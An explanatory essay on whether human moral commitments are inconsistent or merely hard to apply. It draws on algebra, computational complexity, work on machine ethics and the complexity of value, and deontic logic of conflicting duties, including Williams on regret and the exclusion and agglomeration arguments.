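# Is human morality inconsistent, and would that make moral problems unsolvable in principle?

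## What would make a moral problem unsolvable rather than hard?

In algebra, a system of equations is consistent if at least one set of values satisfies all of its equations. The equations a + b = 4 and a + b = 5 each have infinitely many solutions, but together they are inconsistent. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0 = 1, so no values of a and b satisfy both, and no amount of calculation will find any.

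People accept many moral judgments and principles, about promises, killing, fairness, what they owe to strangers and how many people there should be in the future. Philosophers often call these commitments. A moral problem can stay open because it is hard to work out what the commitments imply, in which case more time, more facts or better reasoning should help. It may also stay open because the commitments that give rise to it contradict each other, so that no answer satisfies them all. The debate over which of these describes human morality draws on ethics, logic, the psychology of moral judgment, and metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them is true.

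### Consistency and contradiction

A contradiction is a claim together with its denial. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, separates direct contradictions, such as "lying is wrong" and "lying is not wrong", from indirect ones, which appear only when someone works out what a statement implies. Suppose a person holds that all killing is wrong, that executing murderers is not wrong, and that an execution is a killing. None of these claims directly denies another, but the first and third together imply that executing murderers is wrong, which contradicts the second. Most of the contradictions worth arguing about in ethics are indirect, because few people assert a claim and its denial at the same time.

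Moral rules need a slightly different definition of consistency, since an instruction such as "keep your promises" is neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* uses the philosopher Ruth Marcus's definition, in which a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in all circumstances. "Speak to your brother today" and "do not speak to your brother today" fail this test, because no world allows obedience to both. "Keep your promises" and "help the injured" pass because they would never clash in a world without accidents, even though they clash when a driver on her way to a promised lunch comes upon one. An everyday clash of duties therefore does not by itself make moral rules inconsistent, although adding further principles about duty may.

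Complexity is different from inconsistency. *What if Ethics is Provably Self-Contradictory?*, an online post, grants that a moral system may be ad hoc and extremely complicated as long as it is self-consistent. The post also separates the question of consistency from whether ethics is objective. Rules that people made up can still be consistent, as the rules of chess are.

Queloz points out that one can usually restore consistency simply by adding a qualification, much as Ptolemaic astronomers added epicycles when their model didn't match the planets' observed motions. For example, "never lie" conflicts with "you may lie to save a life", and changing it to "never lie, except to save a life" removes the conflict. People state their principles in short form, so a critic who finds two that conflict may have found only that the speaker left out the exceptions. To make a convincing case for inconsistency,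 the critic has to show that the speaker still accepts both commitments after a chance to qualify them.

### Four ways to resist solution

A problem can defeat the people working on it in at least four ways, and inconsistency is only one of them.

| Kind of problem | In arithmetic | In morality | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intractable | Which of these 300 hundred-digit numbers add up to exactly this total? | Which combination of fifty aid projects does the most good, if projects can help or hinder one another? | A procedure exists, but it takes too long |
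| Undecidable | Does a given polynomial equation have a solution in whole numbers? | Can a given control program ever cause a death, so that its author must stay in custody? | Each case has an answer, but no single procedure gets every case right |
| Inconsistent | a + b = 4 and a + b = 5 | Lying is always wrong, and lying to save a life is not wrong | No answer meets all the requirements |
| Underdetermined | a + b = 4 | Which of two drowning strangers should a rescuer save, if she can reach only one? | Several answers meet all the requirements equally well |

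Intractability comes from the number of combinations. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with a salad bar. Ingredients that taste good separately may taste foul together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination, and each added ingredient doubles the number of combinations. Thirty ingredients allow more than a billion salads, which would take about 34 years to judge at one per second. A mind that could judge a billion per second would need about a second for thirty ingredients, but 13 days for fifty. A best salad exists in every case, but the diner lacks the time to find it, though she can settle for one that is good enough. Computer scientists widely believe, though nobody has proved, that problems of this type have no shortcut that works in general.

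*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) gives an example of an undecidable moral problem. An engineer with a criminal past, who now claims to have repented, delivers the software that will control a railway switch, along with its complete source code. If some sequence of inputs would make the program steer a train onto a track where people are working, the guard ought to keep her in custody. Otherwise, he ought to let her go. One of the two choices is right, and nobody is hiding any information, but no algorithm gives the correct verdict for every program she might have written. The proof rests on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether the program eventually stops.

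Englert and colleagues call the situation artificial, and they make no claim about whether a human guard could do better than a machine. Their result rules out a method that never fails across the infinite range of programs, but it doesn't rule out checking one particular program and clearing its author. So every case still has a right answer, whereas the two equations have none.

An underdetermined problem, by contrast, has more than one right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people would accuse the rescuer of wrongdoing whichever of the two strangers she saves. Her duty is to save one or the other, and she can fulfill it completely by saving either. Anyone who looks for a single correct choice between them has misunderstood the problem and will never find one.

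Plain ignorance doesn't fit in any of these rows. In another scenario from Englert and colleagues, a bystander shoots a villain who is pulling a lever to send a trolley towards some workers. The bystander doesn't know that rust has jammed the switch and that the workers are in no danger. There was a right choice, and the bystander could have recognised it by knowing about the jammed switch.

These cases feel much the same to the person who is stuck. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who wanted to join the Free French forces after the Germans had killed his brother, but whose mother lived with him and had no other consolation. His uncertainty could be explained in three ways. He may not have known whether he would make any difference to the war, and knowing would have made his duty clear. The two duties may have been equally weighty, so that either choice was acceptable.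 Or each duty may have bound him fully, so that he would do wrong whatever he chose.

*Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (McConnell, 1978) compares unresolved moral questions to cases in history or physics where some evidence supports one hypothesis and some supports its rival. Nobody infers from such mixed evidence that neither hypothesis is correct. The comparison is a reason not to conclude that a moral question has no answer just because nobody knows it, but it does not establish that an answer exists. A long record of failure to settle a moral question is thus weak evidence of inconsistency. Stronger evidence would be a valid derivation of a contradiction from commitments that people really hold.

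### Consistent in pairs, inconsistent together

Deriving a contradiction may require many premises at once. For example, any two of the equations a − b = 1, b − c = 1 and c − a = 1 can be solved together. The first two hold when a is 3, b is 2 and c is 1. But adding all three gives 0 = 3.

Moral comparisons can work the same way. Suppose a doctor has one kidney and three patients who need it, and compares them two at a time, deciding each pair by the factor on which the two patients differ most. Alice is much younger than Bob, so she comes before him. Bob is much sicker than Carol, so he comes before her. Carol has waited far longer than Alice, so she comes before Alice. Each verdict is reasonable, and any two are consistent with each other. But all three together leave the doctor with no best patient, because each patient ranks below one of the others.

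The three verdicts contradict each other only if we also assume transitivity, the principle that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. The first two verdicts then imply that Alice comes before Carol, which contradicts the third, assuming that two options cannot each be better than the other. A doctor who rejects transitivity escapes the contradiction, but she still has to give the kidney to somebody. Arguments about moral consistency often depend on background principles like this, and people who accept these principles have often never thought about them.

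McConnell gives a well-known case in which all the claims are general. The first is that some situations require a person to do each of two things when she cannot do both. The second is that a person can do whatever she ought to do. The third is that if she ought to do one thing and ought to do another, she ought to do both. Together the three claims lead to a contradiction, which giving up any one of them removes. McConnell argues for giving up the first, other philosophers have given up the second or the third, and logic alone does not settle who is right.

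So checking moral commitments two at a time can't establish that a whole morality is consistent. If a contradiction arises only when six of twenty commitments are combined, it won't appear in any of the 190 pairs. Ordinary life seldom involves all the relevant commitments at once, which may be why a person can live comfortably for years with an inconsistent set. Checking the whole set also has limits. As Stenseke recounts, Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every formula in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is valid. It follows that no procedure can decide, for every set of commitments written in that logic, whether it is consistent.

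### Whose morality?

"Human morality" can mean one person's commitments, the principles that most people share, or everyone's views taken together. Calling it inconsistent means something different in each case and requires different evidence.

Inconsistency is easiest to establish for the views of all people taken together, because a single disagreement is enough. Vinding's *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, an essay on whether a machine could be made to act on human values, uses a disagreement about population. Some philosophers hold that the ideal future population is zero, while many classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, hold that it is very large. Vinding concludes that humanity's values are "irreconcilably inconsistent" and calls the point trivial. He is right on both counts. But the beliefs of all astronomers about any unsettled question are inconsistent in the same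 sense, and the question may still have an answer. Disagreement shows that people cannot all be right, but it does not show whether any one of them holds contradictory views.

People's moralities can also conflict without any disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conflicts between persons in which one agent ought to do one thing, a second ought to do another, and it is impossible for both to do so. Two parents who each owe their own child the last seat in a lifeboat are in that position, though they may agree on every moral question, including each other's duties.

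To show that the moral principles most people share are inconsistent, someone must prove that the principles conflict and show that people accept them. The online post on self-contradictory ethics relies on a proof from population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, and says that the proof's axioms seem obviously true "to many people". Even if surveys confirmed this for each axiom separately, they wouldn't show that any one person accepts all of them. Suppose any two of three principles are compatible, but all three together are not. One person accepts the first and second, another accepts the second and third, and another accepts the first and third. Each principle then has a two-thirds majority, so the group's shared morality is inconsistent, even though each person's own principles are consistent. To show that individuals are inconsistent, researchers would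 have to ask the same people about all the principles at once.

To show that one person's morality is inconsistent, the evidence must show that she accepts every claim in an inconsistent set at the same time, and in the form that produces the contradiction. It doesn't count if she changed her mind between Monday and Friday, or if she would qualify one of her principles as soon as she saw the problem. Vinding doubts that inconsistency is the main problem for individuals. He argues that a single brain holds far too little information to rank all possible states of the world, so one person's preferences leave most future moral questions underdetermined.

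A brain can hold a short rule that ranks an unlimited number of cases, so the argument from information is weaker than it looks. For example, "the larger number is greater" orders every number, and "more total happiness is better" would order every world for anyone who accepted it without reservation. Vinding's conclusion is more plausible for the many people whose commitments do not reduce to a short rule. Their commitments could still be inconsistent, since a set of commitments can leave some questions unanswered and give contradictory answers to others.

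### What would count as solving it?

"Solve", like "human morality", is ambiguous. In the most demanding sense, solving a moral problem means finding an answer that satisfies every commitment bearing on it. If those commitments are inconsistent, then by definition no such answer exists, and greater intelligence would not help.

A more modest aim is to find the best repair, meaning the best change that makes the set consistent. Some repair is always possible, such as dropping an equation, altering a number, or accepting a compromise that misses both targets by a little. Choosing the best one requires a standard for comparing repairs, which the equations do not provide. Dropping a + b = 4 restores consistency just as well as dropping a + b = 5. Without such a standard, an inconsistent problem can become an underdetermined one.

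Solving can also mean finding out which commitment is false. Suppose that a and b are the lengths of two rods laid end to end, and that one surveyor has reported a total of four metres and another five. At least one of them has made a mistake, and a third measurement may show who. Now suppose that a and b are quantities in an order, and that one owner of a firm has asked the supplier for a total of four and another owner for five. No measurement will help, because neither owner has misreported anything. One or both of them must give way. The equations are the same in both cases, but only the surveyors are trying to report a fact. Philosophers disagree about whether moral commitments are more like the surveyors' reports or the owners' instructions. Queloz reports that for value pluralists, who think that there are several basic values and no common measure for them, even the truths about value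 may not form a consistent whole.

The question of whether human morality is inconsistent, and unsolvable for that reason, therefore has two parts. The first is whether the contradictions that plainly exist across humanity's moral views also exist within one person's commitments and among the principles most people share, and whether they remain after qualification and reflection. The second is whether, if they do remain, any procedure can identify a best repair or a false commitment, given that none can satisfy all the conflicting commitments.

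## How hard can a consistent morality be to apply?

A morality could be free of contradictions and still be too hard to follow. Imagine a foundation whose directors accept a single moral principle, that they should fund whichever combination of projects does the most good. Suppose they can tell at once how much good any given combination would do. Even with no conflicting commitments or missing facts, they may never find out what they ought to fund, because there could be too many combinations to compare.

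The directors' projects affect one another. Free grain saves lives in a famine, but it can ruin the farmers whom another project is helping to sell their crops. A clinic does little good without nurses, and training nurses does little good if they have nowhere to work. The directors therefore can't rate the projects separately and fund those with the best ratings. They have to judge combinations of projects, as the diner at Stenseke's salad bar had to judge whole salads.

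### Why the number of combinations matters

As Mole (2025) explains in *Computational Complexity*, computer scientists measure a task's difficulty by counting the simple operations it takes. They care most about how fast the count grows as the problem gets bigger. Growth is polynomial if the count stays below some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if adding 1 to n multiplies the count, as with 2ⁿ.

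| Projects | Judgments if projects don't interact | Plans of one or two projects | All combinations | Time for all combinations, at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 30 | 465 | 1,073,741,823 | about a second |
| 60 | 60 | 1,830 | about 1.15 billion billion | about 37 years |

With n projects, the number of plans that include at most two is n(n + 1)/2, which is polynomial, so doubling the number of projects roughly quadruples the work. The number of combinations of any size is 2ⁿ − 1, which is exponential. If the order of the projects matters, the count rises even faster. Four projects allow 15 combinations but 64 ordered plans, and ten allow 1,023 combinations but nearly ten million ordered plans.

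To compare problems, computer scientists usually turn them into yes-or-no questions. The foundation's directors could ask whether any combination would save at least 10,000 lives. If somebody names one that would, the directors can check the claim immediately, even if finding it took years. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. P is the class of those a computer can solve in polynomial time without being given evidence.

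Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one knows whether every problem in NP is also in P. The conjecture that some are not is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Choosing the best combination of projects is NP-hard, even if the projects interact only in pairs. If the conjecture is true, no method finds the best combination in polynomial time for every list of projects.

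This is a claim about the worst case, and the directors may face an easier one. Suppose that only ten of their sixty projects interact. The directors can then judge the other fifty one at a time and try all 1,023 combinations of the ten, which makes 1,073 judgments instead of 1.15 billion billion. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if the work grows explosively only with one feature of the problem, here the number of interacting projects.

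### Three moral theories as computations

Stenseke asks what an agent would have to compute to follow each of three families of moral theory exactly. Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes, so they have to predict those outcomes as well as choose among combinations. One standard tool for prediction is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make which others more or less likely. Calculating an exact probability in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating it.

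Predictions also go out of date while the agent is busy elsewhere. Stenseke illustrates this with a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. A babysitter knows what the child in front of her is doing, but the other children move about and get into mischief while she watches that one. Finding the best way to divide the babysitters' attention is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Even deciding whether the best achievable result is better than zero is that hard in general. This rules out a fast method that always comes within a fixed fraction of the best result, since it could also be used to tell whether the best result was zero. If an agent sees only part of her situation and must plan for an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable.

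Deontologists judge actions by rules and duties, which seems to take much less work. Stenseke cites a comparison by Lindner and colleagues in which the time needed to check a plan against duties grew only in proportion to the size of the problem, while the utilitarian check was far harder. But an agent can follow rules quickly only if it can recognise when they apply. For a self-driving car, "Do not harm others" includes avoiding collisions, but a classroom robot could cause harm in too many different ways to list.

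The Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you", also takes little computation in its simplest version. An agent with 20 possible actions and 50 preferences needs at most 1,000 checks. But under this version, a judge who does not want to go to prison could never send a criminal there. If she instead consults 1,000 other people's preferences, 50 for each person, the number of checks rises to a million. A computer can still do that easily, but the judge now has to know what all those people want.

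Some deontologists want rules that would serve everyone well if everyone followed them. Game theorists study the related problem of finding an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Finding the equilibrium with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard. But in many kinds of game, a computer can quickly find some equilibrium in which people coordinate by a shared signal, as drivers do at traffic lights. A workable convention is therefore much easier for a community to find than the best one.

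Virtue ethicists put character first, and they hold that people acquire good judgment through experience. Stenseke analyses only the learning, because he thinks the rest of the theory is too bound up with human life to compute. Suppose that a learner is trying to pick out courageous acts, and that one of a finite number |H| of candidate rules is exactly right. If she sees n randomly chosen examples with correct verdicts and adopts any rule that fits them all, a standard result gives the number that will suffice:

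n = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

Here ε is the share of future cases she is willing to get wrong, and δ is the risk she accepts of doing worse than that. With a million candidate rules, an error rate of 5 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, 369 examples are enough. With a billion candidates, 507 are enough. So if future cases come from the same source as the examples, the main difficulty can be finding a rule that fits the examples rather than getting enough of them.

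Inconsistency in the examples would make this search harder. Some rules give each relevant factor a weight and approve an act if the weighted total passes a threshold. If a rule of this kind fits all the verdicts, a computer can find one in polynomial time, but if none does, finding the one that fits best is NP-hard. There might be no perfect fit because the right rule has a different form, or because the teacher judged identical cases differently.

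Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible, assuming that P and NP differ. The conclusion is sound if "perfect" means always finding the exact optimum in polynomial time, but many moral theories permit some actions that fall short of the optimum. Stenseke replies that defenders of these theories must then justify how far short an action may fall. That is a fair demand, though meeting it takes moral argument rather than more computation.

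He also considers the more sceptical conclusion that no moral language can be decidable as long as people disagree about what moral terms mean. But such disagreement does not make a language undecidable. Two people may define "lie" differently, and a computer could still apply either definition to every sentence.

Stenseke proposes that moral thought and behaviour must stay within what agents can feasibly compute, which he calls the Moral Tractability Thesis. For psychologists, this narrows the range of plausible theories about how people make moral judgments, although he admits that it rests on speculative assumptions about the mind. For philosophers, it sets the standard that a theory meant to guide action should not require computations its intended users can't carry out. The thesis also bears on blame, because someone who did wrong for lack of time, memory or knowledge may be less at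 fault than someone who had enough of all three.

The standard resembles the principle that a person can do whatever she ought to do. A consequentialist can accept the standard for methods of decision but reject it as a test of which actions are right. She might say that the best combination of projects is the right one to fund even if no one can identify it, and that the directors are blameless if they fund another after a reasonable search.

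### Values with no short description

The foundation's principle takes one sentence to state but may take centuries to apply. Many writers on AI call human values complex in a different sense, meaning that a full statement of those values would be very long. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A million zeros have low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program can print them, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

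Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, argues that human values are more like the coin tosses than the zeros. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. He argues that freedom can't be removed from the list by treating it as a means to happiness, because an agent that cared only about happiness, and had the power to maximise it, would have no use for freedom. It would produce a large number of brains fixed at maximum happiness. Anyone who objects to that outcome values something besides happiness, so the list can't be shortened this way.

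Yudkowsky also offers a more general reason to expect that no simple formula will capture human values: most strings of data can't be compressed. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. But this holds for strings chosen at random, and human values did not arise that way. The motions of the planets would also have looked like a long list of facts before Newton found the short laws behind them. Yudkowsky grants that no single argument refutes every proposed simplification, so his case depends largely on the failure of past attempts, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure.

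Yudkowsky allows for one odd exception, a fairly short program that might specify human values by simulating evolution over and over until it produced a species like ours. Running it would take an absurd amount of computing and would create and destroy billions of thinking beings along the way. He therefore denies only that there is a short description people could acceptably use.

None of this makes human values inconsistent. A book that gave one verdict for each of a million possible situations, with no pattern at all, would have no short summary, but it would be consistent as long as no situation appeared twice. A short rule can be inconsistent, such as "Always lie and never lie". A person can value both freedom and happiness without contradicting herself. She could rank every mixture of the two consistently, even if how much of one she would give up for the other varied from case to case.

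Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile presupposes some consistency in human values. He holds that a small omission from a description of value can ruin the result. In his example, a machine works from a description of a good life that is complete except for the requirement that somebody be conscious to live it, and it creates nothing of value. The argument compares a faulty description with a correct one. If people's commitments contradict each other, no description is faithful to all of them, and somebody has to decide what to change before anyone can write the correct version.

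### What a hard problem still allows

Several ways of coping with hard problems, such as approximation, depend on there being an answer. Suppose that the foundation's projects don't interact, but that they have different costs and the budget covers any one of them but not all. Picking the best affordable selection is still NP-hard. But the directors can rank the projects by how much good each does per pound and fund them in that order until the next one no longer fits. The funded projects and that next one would together do at least as much good as any affordable selection, so either the funded projects or the next one alone must do at least half as much good as the best selection. If the directors take the better of the two, they know they have reached at least half of the optimum, even without knowing what the optimum is. No such guarantee is possible for a + b = 4 and a + b = 5, because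 together they have no solution to approximate.

Rules of thumb work in a similar way. If the directors suspect that clinics should usually be funded first, they can test that rule on lists of ten projects, for which a computer can find the best selection immediately. If the rule does well on those, they have some reason to trust it on lists of sixty. But if somebody holds without qualification that lying is always wrong and that lying to save a life is not wrong, any rule of thumb she adopts for such lies will go against one of these commitments. She can't test the rule against correct answers, because her commitments don't supply any.

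More computing power helps with a hard problem too, though less than one might hope. If the directors must try every combination, a computer a thousand times as fast lets them consider about ten more projects in the same time. If their commitments were contradictory, they would only find out sooner that no option satisfies them all. The contrast has limits, since the kindergarten problem is also hard to approximate. But it has a best solution, and a babysitter who finds a better schedule has made progress towards it.

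### Can people tell which problem they have?

People can't always tell a hard problem from an inconsistent one, which limits the practical use of all this. Suppose a woman's two brothers both ask her for a loan. She thinks she must lend to at least one of them, because family should help family. To be fair, she must lend to the younger if she lends to the elder, and to the elder if she lends to the younger. But she must not lend to both, because her children would go hungry. She can satisfy any three of these four commitments, but not all four.

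She can discover this by checking the four possibilities, which are to lend to both, to the elder only, to the younger only, or to neither. Each breaks one commitment. Every further yes-or-no question doubles the number of possibilities. With a hundred questions, a computer that checked a billion possibilities a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

Logicians call this the satisfiability problem. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of simple statements makes every formula built from them with "and", "or" and "not" true. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that it is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. It was the first problem proved to be NP-complete. If P and NP differ, no method can test every set of commitments of this simple kind for consistency in polynomial time.

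A course of action that satisfies every commitment proves that the commitments are consistent, and anyone can check that proof quickly. Proving that they are inconsistent may require ruling out an enormous number of possibilities, and most computer scientists doubt that a short proof always exists. A person who has searched for a long time without finding a course of action that satisfies every commitment can't tell from that alone whether one exists. Finding the smallest number of commitments to give up is at least as hard as determining whether they are consistent, because that number is zero exactly when they are.

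Most moral principles refer to "all" persons or "some" action, so they need the richer language of first-order logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* quotes a textbook in which David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called deciding validity or satisfiability the main problem of mathematical logic. A formula is valid exactly when its denial is unsatisfiable, so Church and Turing's result about validity applies to consistency too.

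In first-order logic, consistency is harder to confirm than inconsistency. Kurt Gödel proved in his 1930 dissertation that the standard rules of first-order logic are complete, so a contradiction can be derived from any inconsistent set of statements in finitely many steps. A computer that worked through all possible derivations in order would eventually find one. If the set is consistent, the search may go on for ever, and there is no general way to know when to stop, so even centuries of failing to derive a contradiction from a morality would not prove it consistent.

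These results also concern the worst case. Programs for the satisfiability problem routinely handle industrial examples with many thousands of statements, and logicians have found large parts of first-order logic in which consistency is decidable. If somebody wrote out her moral commitments in full, a computer might well be able to test them for consistency within minutes. Writing them out, with every exception, would probably be harder.

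Unaided human beings have a harder time. Philosophers who model belief formally often treat consistency as a minimum condition of rationality, as though a person could compare everything she believed. Cherniak (1983) objected to such idealised pictures of memory and argued for a theory of minimal rationality based on how human memory is actually organised. On a view like his, a person who fails to notice a contradiction among her commitments has not necessarily been careless.

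When a contradiction follows from only a few commitments, however, anyone can check the derivation line by line. The argument about conflicting duties that McConnell discusses, for example, has only three premises, and a reader can follow it without a computer.

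## When two duties clash, do they contradict each other?

*Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) illustrates a conflict of duties with the case of Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven o'clock and another at a distant gym at the same time. She ought to keep each promise, but she can't keep both. If her situation involves a contradiction, it is easy to show that human morality is inconsistent, because nearly everyone thinks people should keep their promises, and clashes like hers are common.

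### Kant and Mill

Immanuel Kant denied that duties could clash. Monkman (2018), in *Damned If You Do, Damned If You Don't*, quotes his claim that "a conflict of duties and obligations is inconceivable". Kant took moral truths to be necessary truths. Since a necessary truth can't give way to another truth, he thought no duty could give way to another.

Kant still needed to explain why duties seem to clash. Monkman borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Timmons, in which Lizbeth is hiding Tom from a murderous gang and a gang member comes to her door to ask where he is. She seems to have a duty not to lie and a duty to protect Tom. On Timmons's reading of Kant, she has grounds for both duties, but only the stronger ground creates an actual duty, which Timmons thinks is the duty to protect Tom. Kant himself condemned the lie in a very similar case in an 1797 essay, but either way Lizbeth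 has only one actual duty.

John Stuart Mill accepted that everyday moral rules conflict, and he wanted a single higher principle to decide between them. McConnell points to the last paragraph of chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism*, where Mill seems to assume that an adequate theory leaves no dilemmas. Mill's principle was utility, so Mary should break whichever promise would cause less unhappiness if broken. If breaking either would cause equal unhappiness, she may break either, and her problem is underdetermined rather than inconsistent.

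### Deriving a contradiction

We can use deontic logic, the logic of obligation, to check whether Kant was right to see something impossible here. Logicians write OA for "she ought to do A" and ¬ for "not". Suppose a woman ought to close a door (OA) and also ought not to close it (O¬A). The denial of OA is ¬OA, "it is not the case that she ought to close the door", which is different from O¬A. So the two statements do not directly contradict each other, although they sound as if they do.

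To get a contradiction, one has to add the axiom that obligations do not conflict:

OA → ¬O¬A

The axiom says that if she ought to do something, then it is not the case that she ought not to do it. So OA implies ¬O¬A, which is the negation of O¬A. The axiom follows from the principles that whatever a person ought to do is permissible and that no permissible action is forbidden, both of which look true by definition.

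Mary has a duty to meet the friend at the airport (OA) and a duty to meet the friend at the gym (OB), so her duties don't have the form OA and O¬A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two ways of deriving a contradiction from duties like hers.

The exclusion argument relies on the fact that going to the gym excludes going to the airport:

1. Mary ought to do A. (OA)
2. Mary ought to do B. (OB)
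3. She can't do both, so doing B necessarily involves not doing A.
4. If doing one thing necessarily involves doing or not doing another, and she ought to do the first, then she ought to do or not do the other accordingly.
5. So she ought not to do A. (O¬A, from 2, 3 and 4)
6. But it is not the case that she ought not to do A. (¬O¬A, from 1 and the axiom that obligations do not conflict)

The agglomeration argument is the one that McConnell discusses, and it combines the two duties into one:

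1. Mary ought to do A. (OA)
2. Mary ought to do B. (OB)
3. She can't do both.
4. If she ought to do A and ought to do B, then she ought to do both.
5. So she ought to do both. (O(A and B), from 1, 2 and 4)
6. If she ought to do something, she can do it.
7. So it is not the case that she ought to do both. (¬O(A and B), from 3 and 6)

### Which premise to give up

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who wants to avoid the contradiction has to reject a premise. Philosophers who think there are no moral dilemmas, such as Earl Conee, Michael Zimmerman and David Brink, deny that lines 1 to 3 are ever all true. They agree that people have conflicting moral reasons, but deny that anyone ever has two all-things-considered duties that she can't fulfil together.

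Two defenders of dilemmas, E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg, gave up the principle that "ought" implies "can". Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave a reason to doubt it that doesn't depend on dilemmas. In his example, as Beirlaen recounts it, Adams ought to meet Brown in a bar at five and knows he must leave work by half past four to get there, but he decides to stay at work. After half past four he can't meet Brown at five, so the principle implies that he no longer ought to. He seems to have escaped a duty by making himself unable to fulfil it.

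Beirlaen replies that an agent who does this isn't rational in the way morality presupposes. That hardly helps, since people do behave like this and others blame them for it. A simpler reply is that Adams did wrong at half past four, when he could still have left. A defender of the principle can blame him for that choice without claiming that he ought to do something impossible at five.

Bernard Williams, in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), gave up agglomeration instead, and so did Bas van Fraassen. Williams argued that someone who knows she is in a conflict thinks she ought to do each thing, but not that she ought to do both. He pointed out that "can" works the same way, since Mary can go to the airport and can go to the gym, but can't do both.

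Rejecting agglomeration altogether also blocks useful inferences, as Beirlaen shows with an example from John Horty. The law of Smith's country requires him either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service. As a pacifist, he ought not to fight. He should obviously perform the alternative service, but in standard deontic logic we can derive this only by first combining the two duties. Beirlaen therefore proposes that people may combine duties only when they can fulfil them together. Smith can fulfil both of his duties, but Mary can't fulfil both of hers, although she could have if the meeting at the airport had been at ten. This restriction blocks the agglomeration argument and keeps the useful inferences. Logicians have also built several other systems that tolerate conflicting obligations.

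The exclusion argument doesn't use agglomeration, so a defender of dilemmas needs a separate answer to it. The usual answer is to reject line 4. Critics of principles like line 4 often cite the Good Samaritan paradox, but this objection applies only to a version of line 4 that covers other people's actions, and the exclusion argument needs only a version that covers Mary's own. In the paradox, the Samaritan ought to help a man whom robbers have wounded, and he can't help a wounded man unless somebody has wounded him. So it seems to follow that somebody ought to have wounded the man, which is absurd.

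A better answer depends on what "necessarily" means. Most systems of deontic logic include a version of line 4 that covers only logical necessity. Mary can't keep both appointments because of distance, not logic, so line 5 doesn't follow from this version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version covers physical necessity as well. Someone who accepts only the logical version escapes the contradiction but loses some ordinary reasoning about means. If Mary ought to visit her mother on an island, and the ferry is the only way to get there, it seems to follow that she ought to take the ferry. The logical version doesn't support that conclusion, because logic alone doesn't make the ferry necessary.

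Few people give up the axiom that obligations do not conflict. Lemmon remarked that a deontic logic without it would contain only truisms and paradoxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore considers the exclusion argument stronger than the agglomeration argument, even though philosophers have mostly debated the latter, perhaps because of Williams's influence. John Holbo accepts the principles only for ideal worlds. He thinks that in the actual world they are a reason to keep looking for a permissible option, though there may not be one.

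If the only reason to reject a principle is that dilemmas exist, the debate reaches a standoff, because opponents can use the same principle to deny that dilemmas exist. Defenders of dilemmas therefore need other evidence that a person in Mary's position really has two duties.

### Regret and the duty not acted on

Williams looked for that evidence in what people feel afterwards. He compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Suppose a man believes a shop closes at five and also that it will be open at six. Once he notices the conflict, he knows at least one of the beliefs is false, and when he finds out which, he has no reason to keep believing it. But suppose he wants to spend August in Rome and also wants to spend it in Oslo. If he chooses Rome, he hasn't discovered that his wish to see Oslo was mistaken, and he may go on regretting what he missed.

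Williams thought that moral conflicts were more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. His main example was Agamemnon, the Greek commander who learned that his fleet could sail for Troy only if he sacrificed his daughter. Whatever Agamemnon does, the duty he doesn't act on may still have been real, and he may rightly regret failing in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, Williams argued in another paper that rational people must think conflicts between beliefs can ultimately be eliminated, but need not think the same of ethical conflicts. On this view, moral commitments are more like the instructions of the firm's two owners than like the surveyors' reports.

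Other philosophers use the point about regret to argue that moral dilemmas exist. Sartre's student will rightly feel guilty whether he leaves his mother to join the Free French or stays with her and doesn't fight. But guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, they argue, so the student does wrong whatever he chooses.

The weak point is the claim that the student should feel guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an army medic who, to save a soldier's life, has to amputate his leg without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she causes, but she has no reason to think she did wrong. Regret can be as painful as guilt, but only guilt includes the belief that one has done wrong. So the claim that the student should feel guilt rather than regret assumes that he did wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

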